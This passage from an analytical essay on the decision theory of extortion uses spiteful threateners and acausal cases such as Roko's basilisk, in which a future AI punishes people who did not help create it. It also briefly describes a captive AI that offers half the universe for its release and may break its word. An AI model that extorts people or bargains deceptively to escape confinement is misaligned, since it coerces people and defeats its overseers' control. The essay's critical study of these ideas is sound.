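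The symmetry may break in the targets' favour, for example because different targets might cooperate, as the commenter suggests. Baumann adds that an agent that doesn't yet know whether it will be a threatener or a target has some reason to favour a policy of never using extortion, because others who reason similarly may decide the same way. He also reports an argument that being worse at prediction can be an advantage. If Alice can predict Bob perfectly and he can't predict her, she sees that his refusal rate is fixed, but he can't see that she has resolved to ignore it, so her resolution doesn't make him pay.

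The commenter thinks other considerations favour threateners. One might be that Alice chooses when to make a threat, so she can commit to it before Bob has heard of her. Samin is more optimistic and expects smart agents to make very few threats, but he hasn't derived this from a formal theory. When a reader asked whether anyone could, another remembered Yudkowsky saying at a party that it was an open problem. Bob's 40% is a good rate against threateners who adapt to him, but until somebody solves that problem, he has no proof that they will.

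### Refusing when the harm is certain

Suppose Alice has engineered her hatred, and Bob's die lands on a number that means he should refuse. The roll can't affect her decision to change herself, which she has already made. If he refuses, he loses $10,000 to avoid paying $1,000.

Schwarz has this kind of case in mind when he calls refusal insane. His blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, so even a committed refuser might face her. Once threatened, an agent who pays does much better than one who refuses, unless we also count the threats that refusers never receive.

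The die makes his objection more vivid because Bob could roll again. A defender of the rule has to say that if Bob would roll again, he never had a 40% policy, and a good predictor would have known that. Samin adds that you don't need to bind yourself in advance, because you can do whatever wins. Schwarz would reply that paying wins when the button is about to be pressed.

However, Samin's rule is much less vulnerable than a policy of never paying to Schwarz's example, in which the blackmailer asks for only $1. If refusal would cost the blackmailer $500, as it would cost Alice, and she had no other expenses, the victim could pay 500 times out of 501 and still keep such demands unprofitable. This would cost Bob about $21 on average, which is $20 more than paying every time but isn't obviously insane. If the blackmailer had spent even $1 on finding out the secret, Bob could pay essentially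 every time.

The two sides also agree that Bob should pay the natural sadist. They disagree about whether he should pay an Alice who made herself hate him, and about how often he should refuse, and risk ruin, when she might be either.

For the vengeful streak that Schwarz suggests as an alternative to make Bob refuse, he would have to care more than six times as much about Alice losing a dollar as about keeping one himself. Alice gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he refuses, so his spite has to make a $1,500 difference to her outweigh a $9,000 difference to him. Alice's threat, by contrast, becomes sincere at a spite of 0.05. A Bob vengeful enough to refuse her would also refuse the natural sadist, who would ruin him every time.

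### Threateners who punish refusal

Yudkowsky argues for refusing threats on the grounds that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock. He made the argument in a discussion of *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, a post about people who planned to vote for the candidate they considered worse on Israel so that the other party would work harder for their votes. Nobody bothers to threaten a rock, and behaving like one is easy, so an agent that does worse than a rock should behave like one. He illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can also press Nuke, which gives both −100. You might threaten to press it unless the other player cooperates while you defect, but you would have no reason to threaten a rock that always defects.

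He allows one exception, for an agent that wants to punish particular ways of making decisions and will accept a loss to do it. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) describes a threatener with a practical reason to behave this way, and asks whether you would really defy it or do the sensible thing and surrender. This threatener occasionally nukes a rock so that its other victims won't think they can escape by turning into rocks.

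We can add this motive to Bob's calculation. Suppose each time Alice ruins somebody who refused, she collects r dollars from other shopkeepers who hear about it and would otherwise have stopped paying. A refusal then costs her $500 − r instead of $500. If r is $400, Bob's limit falls from 40% to about 18%. If r is $600, the limit falls to zero, and above that amount Alice profits by threatening Bob even if she is sure he will refuse.

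Bob is then in much the same position as with a natural sadist, because his refusal doesn't deter her. But she profits from other targets' payments, not from enjoying his ruin, so if they also stopped paying, r would be zero and she would have no reason to go on. This makes cooperation between targets more valuable but also harder to start, because she makes examples of the first few who refuse.

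Making an example of people works only if the threatener loses little by doing it. Pressing her button costs Alice $500, which half of one payment covers. In the game with the Nuke option, if each surrender were worth 4 points to the threatener, nuking one rock would cancel the gains from 25 surrenders, so a threatener who met many rocks would soon have to stop.

Some agents might harm refusers out of dislike, without wanting anything from anyone. Schwarz imagines someone who gives followers of functional decision theory terrible choices and causal decision theorists excellent ones, and says it would be unwise to build agents that follow functional decision theory in such a world. For Bob, one person who ruined him for being a refuser would cancel the benefit of deterring ten demands for $1,000. But any policy can attract punishment. A government might fine people who pay ransoms, for example,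 which would make refusing more attractive. Unless Bob has evidence about which kind of punisher he is likely to meet, the mere possibility of punishers gives him little reason to change his refusal rate.

Governments also punish refusers for the practical reason that it encourages others to obey. Samin argued that the threat of punishment wouldn't work on smarter people if its only purpose was to prevent crime. A reader replied that a smart person today still shouldn't ignore the threat, because the state has an interest in punishing them to keep everybody else obedient. Samin answered that a society of mostly smart people would overthrow a government that made unfair threats. That may be true, but a smart person who refused while most others obeyed would still go to prison.

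## Threateners known only by reasoning about them

In the cases so far, Bob could hear Alice's demand, ask how long she had hated him, and look at the button. In acausal extortion the parties never communicate, so he can't observe what Alice wants or how she came to want it, and he may not know whether she exists. He has only his beliefs about which agents exist and how they came to want what they want.

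The best-known example is a 2010 thought experiment. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* describes how a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a powerful future AI might punish people who had imagined it but hadn't helped create it, because the prospect of punishment would have given them a reason to help. Other users broadly rejected the argument. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, banned the topic for several years, which drew far more attention to it.

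To put the same structure in terms of Alice and Bob, suppose Alice hasn't been born yet. One day she will own the button, and Bob is deciding whether to leave $1,000 where she will find it. He suspects she will ruin him in his old age if he leaves nothing. Nobody has asked him for anything, but if he is right about her, he has the same choice as before.

This Alice comes later in the same world, so she can look up what Bob did. Some forum participants wouldn't call this case acausal. In the purer version, the two are so far apart that no information can ever pass between them. Each can affect only what is near them, including things the other cares about, and Alice has to work out Bob's choice by reasoning.

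### Why an ordinary extortionist might not bother

The most common reassurance is that Alice would have no reason to carry out the threat. By the time she owns the button, Bob has either left the money or not, so pressing it would cost her $500 without changing what he did. Yudkowsky made this point about Roko's AI in 2014, writing that an agent that follows through "just expends resources at no gain to itself". The same conclusion follows from causal decision theory, since harm in the future can't cause a payment in the past. If Bob can see that Alice follows that theory, he can safely leave nothing.

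Yudkowsky didn't think this was enough by itself, because some decision theories reject the reasoning behind it. If the players know enough about each other, these theories recommend cooperating in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. According to the Alignment Forum page, an agent that can commit itself to keeping a promise when it would rather not can also commit itself to carrying out a threat that goes against its interests. Nobody has formally shown that any logical decision theory gives in to such threats, but an equilibrium free of blackmail has no formal definition either.

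He therefore added a second obstacle. Alice would much rather have Bob believe the threat than carry it out. Suppose Bob leaves the money half the time if she would really press. Being willing to press then brings her $500 in payments on average and costs her $250 in pressing. A bluffer doesn't have that expense, so Alice does better by being sincere only if Bob would leave money for a bluffer less than a quarter of the time. Bob would have to be good at judging whether Alice is bluffing, even though she hasn't been born.

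Bob could also make himself harder to extort. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that targets can publicly announce that they will never give in, so that giving in would damage their credibility. An Alice who comes later could read the announcement.

### An Alice who wants to press the button

Both obstacles arise only if carrying out the harm leaves the threatener worse off. If Alice's spite is 0.08, pressing the button is worth $300 to her after expenses, so she doesn't need an unusual decision theory to press it, even though Bob's choice is already settled.

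But she may not spare him if he pays. As before, ruining him would still gain her $220 once she has his $1,000. In person, Bob could insist that she hand over the button first, but he can't do that with someone he has only reasoned about.

| What Alice wants | Her gain from pressing if Bob left nothing | Her gain from pressing if he left $1,000 | Would leaving the money help him? |
|---|---|---|---|
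| Only money | −$500 | −$500 | No, unless she has committed herself to the threat |
| Spite of 0.08 | +$300 | +$220 | Only if she would keep her side of the bargain |
| Spite of 1 | +$9,500 | +$8,500 | No, because $1,000 is too little for her to hold back |
| To ruin only people who left her nothing | +$300 | −$500 | Yes |

So the usual reassurance doesn't apply to a sincere threatener, but she still can't get anything from a careful target unless her harm depends on what he does. An Alice who would ruin Bob whether or not he pays gives him no reason to pay. The payment must also be worth more to her than the harm she gives up, which rules out the Alice with a spite of 1 unless Bob leaves at least $4,750.

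If the threatener can't look up Bob's choice, she also needs a model of him good enough that her conclusion depends on what he chooses. One forum participant argued that nothing you do can matter to an agent that you have no causal contact with. Another replied that your choice determines what the agent concludes if it reasons about you correctly. If the threatener's conclusion doesn't depend on Bob's choice, the harm doesn't either, and he can ignore it when deciding what to do.

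Bob needs a good model of her too. Suppose her spite is 0.08, and he leaves the money half the time for an Alice who would honestly spare him. She then does better by being honest only if he would leave it less than 39% of the time for an Alice who would take it and press anyway. This condition is easier to meet than the ordinary extortionist's, because holding back costs her only $220. But if Bob's model of her is vague, he is equally likely to pay either kind of Alice, and she gains by cheating.

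Another forum essay makes this point about a captive AI that promises half the universe in exchange for its release. Someone glances at its code, guesses there is a 50% chance it keeps promises, and releases it because those odds seem good. They get nothing, because they would have made the same guess about an AI that was going to break its word. Buying off a sincere threatener is a trade, so it has all the difficulties of trading with someone you can't observe.

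The Alice who wants to ruin only people who left her nothing avoids these difficulties. She wants to press if Bob refuses and not if he pays, so he doesn't have to trust her. If she comes later, she can check what he left, so she doesn't need to model him. She isn't far-fetched, since vengeful people often resent those who didn't help them. But unless her resentment is narrower still, she would also ruin people who had never thought of her, so Bob doesn't put himself in more danger by thinking about her.

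### Agents with opposite wishes

Bob also has to know what the possible agent would want from him. In the forum discussions, one participant imagined two AIs that hate each other and both want to exist. If Bob helps the first, the second has a reason to punish him, and vice versa. There may be many more agents, most of them wanting things nobody has thought of, so he doesn't know which one to please.

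A worried participant answered that the possibilities aren't equally likely. A future AI probably wants to exist, and the version that people discuss most may be a natural one for agents to converge on. The first participant replied that making one AI more likely makes another less likely, so Bob can't decide which AI to help just from knowing that AIs generally want to exist. How well known an idea is also has little to do with which AIs people end up building.

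The worried participant also objected that an agent with exactly the opposite aims is often more complicated than the original, and so less likely. An AI might want to fill the universe with spheres of water, but few would want to fill it with whatever the opposite of that is. This seems right, but any two agents that want the whole universe for different purposes are rivals, even if their aims aren't opposite.

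The possibilities don't have to cancel exactly, either. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 3% chance of an Alice who will ruin him if he leaves nothing, and a 2% chance of a rival who will ruin him if he leaves Alice money. Leaving the money lowers his risk by one percentage point, which is worth $100 to him, but costs him $1,000. For leaving it to be worthwhile, the difference between the two chances would have to be more than p/H, or one in ten, as in an ordinary encounter.

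This argument survives if some agents enjoy doing harm, because it concerns what they want Bob to do, not whether they lose anything by carrying out the threat. It gets weaker as the harm gets larger. If the harm were a thousand times the payment, paying would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of the harm by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and Bob can't estimate probabilities about imaginary people that precisely. A similar problem in decision theory is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a small sum and claims that an enormous amount depends on it. One participant thought it reasonable to fall back on common sense when a strange argument is this hard to evaluate. That isn't a proof, but a decision method is probably bad if it lets anyone extract $1,000 by describing a bad enough outcome.

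Another participant argued that if there are at least 10^100 possible agents, any particular one is too unlikely to be worth considering. But this gives every possible agent equal weight, and an agent that will live on Bob's own planet surely deserves more weight than one chosen at random.

### A norm against extortion

Another argument is that extortionists like Bob would have to take everyone else into account, not only Alice, because civilisations would share some norms. A forum writer who has proved theorems about this kind of cooperation expects distant civilisations to agree mainly on general norms, which they could find by reasoning without simulating one another in detail. The writer thinks these norms are likely to include respect for boundaries, such as not entering someone's home or civilisation without their consent.

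Yudkowsky has similarly argued that sane agents should oppose agents that threaten to bring about whatever their victims most dislike, because sane agents wouldn't want to live in a world where such tactics are common in negotiations. He doesn't think they should respond by threatening what the extortionist most dislikes. According to the Alignment Forum page, he was discussing races to make commitments, not Roko's argument.

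Readers objected that a very powerful agent has less to fear from others and so less reason to accept the norm. They also said the parties might not count humans as advanced enough to protect, much as people rarely extend their own norms to animals. One reader suspected that most of the agents involved would be AIs that other civilisations had built by accident, whose preferences are hard to guess. The writer who proposed the norms doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey them automatically.

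Agents that value harm for its own sake have less reason to agree to a norm against extortion. An ordinary extortionist might give up extortion in return for not being extorted, but the spiteful Alice would also be giving up something she enjoys, so she would agree only if she valued the protection more than the harm. The costly-execution and no-influence tests also classify her demand as an offer to trade, so a norm that used those tests to define extortion would permit it. A norm against crossing other people's boundaries without consent would apply to her whatever her reasons.

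So the argument works only if the norm forbids the harm itself and other agents are willing and able to enforce it. One participant promised to side against agents that make such threats and against anyone who helps them. The worried participant wondered whether there might be an endless series of enforcers, each punishing those below it, with an extortionist among them. The reply was that cooperators should form stronger coalitions, and that a general agreement to prevent such threats is simpler, and therefore easier to converge on, than any particular reason for making them. That is plausible, but nobody in the discussion showed it.

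A reader also suggested that civilisations might merge their preferences into one set and act on it. The writer replied that an agent could exaggerate its preferences beforehand to get more out of the merger. For example, if Alice made herself hate Bob ten times as much, a careless merger would give her hatred more weight. The parties would first have to agree on a rule about where preferences came from.

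### How well people can model such agents

Yudkowsky thinks nobody on Earth knows enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. A LessWrong moderator similarly thinks you would need something like a planet-sized brain to simulate an AI well enough to make a specific deal with it.

One objection is that even a rough model of the AI might be enough to give it a reason to carry out the harm. If doing so made people even slightly more likely to comply, an AI with a great deal to gain might find it worthwhile. But this requires that people's likelihood of complying depend on whether the AI would really do it, and someone who is frightened by the idea of Alice is just as frightened if she is bluffing.

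This argument still holds for the Alice with a spite of 0.08, though it now protects only Bob's money. He has no reason to pay because he can't tell whether paying would stop her, but she may still ruin him. The argument doesn't cover the Alice who resents only people who left her nothing, because Bob doesn't have to judge whether she will keep a bargain. Against her, he has to rely on rival agents and norms.

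The argument is also about people, and one researcher who agrees that extortion between humans and future AIs probably doesn't work still worries about what AIs might do to each other once they can model one another well. *Babyeater's dilemma* imagines a humanity that has simulated large numbers of alien civilisations to find out what they want. A commenter objected that humanity wouldn't do this, because it would expose itself to blackmail from some of the simulated worlds.

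The moderator regularly hears from people who are distressed by these ideas, and finds that further explanation rarely satisfies them. The moderator instead suggests sleep, exercise, time with friends and, if the worry persists, a therapist. The moderator also knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously without worrying about extortion.

### Where a possible agent's preference came from

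Under the origin rule, Bob treats an agent with an engineered preference as if its maker were threatening him. But a merely possible Alice has no history for him to investigate, so he has to imagine one. Under the rule, he may pay her if he imagines that she was born hating him, but must refuse if he imagines that she made herself hate him. He can't base his decision on which history he happened to think of first.

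He can still use the rule to decide which agents to count when he estimates the danger of leaving nothing. He can exclude those that would acquire the preference only if they expected him to give in. If they predict him well and he refuses, they never acquire it.

Agents that predict Bob badly also have little reason to become spiteful, because they don't meet Miller and colleagues' condition that others can at least partly observe what they want. Suppose becoming spiteful costs Alice $100. Bob can't see whether she has done it, so he is exactly as likely to leave money for her if she hasn't, and she has wasted $100. Even among agents that can observe each other, Macé and colleagues expect others to underreact when an AI becomes more spiteful. Bob can't react to Alice's actual spite at all, because he has only general beliefs about people like her.

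The remaining agents would resent him for leaving nothing even if nobody had ever been expected to pay. The origin rule permits him to pay them, but he would have to know what they resent, and he has no sample from which to estimate how common they are or how many others would resent him for leaving money. Without those numbers, he can't make the earlier comparison between paying everyone and refusing everyone, and he has no reason to leave $1,000 for one imagined stranger over another. If he found real evidence about a particular agent, such as its code or a record of how it had treated other people, he could ask, as usual, where its preference came from.
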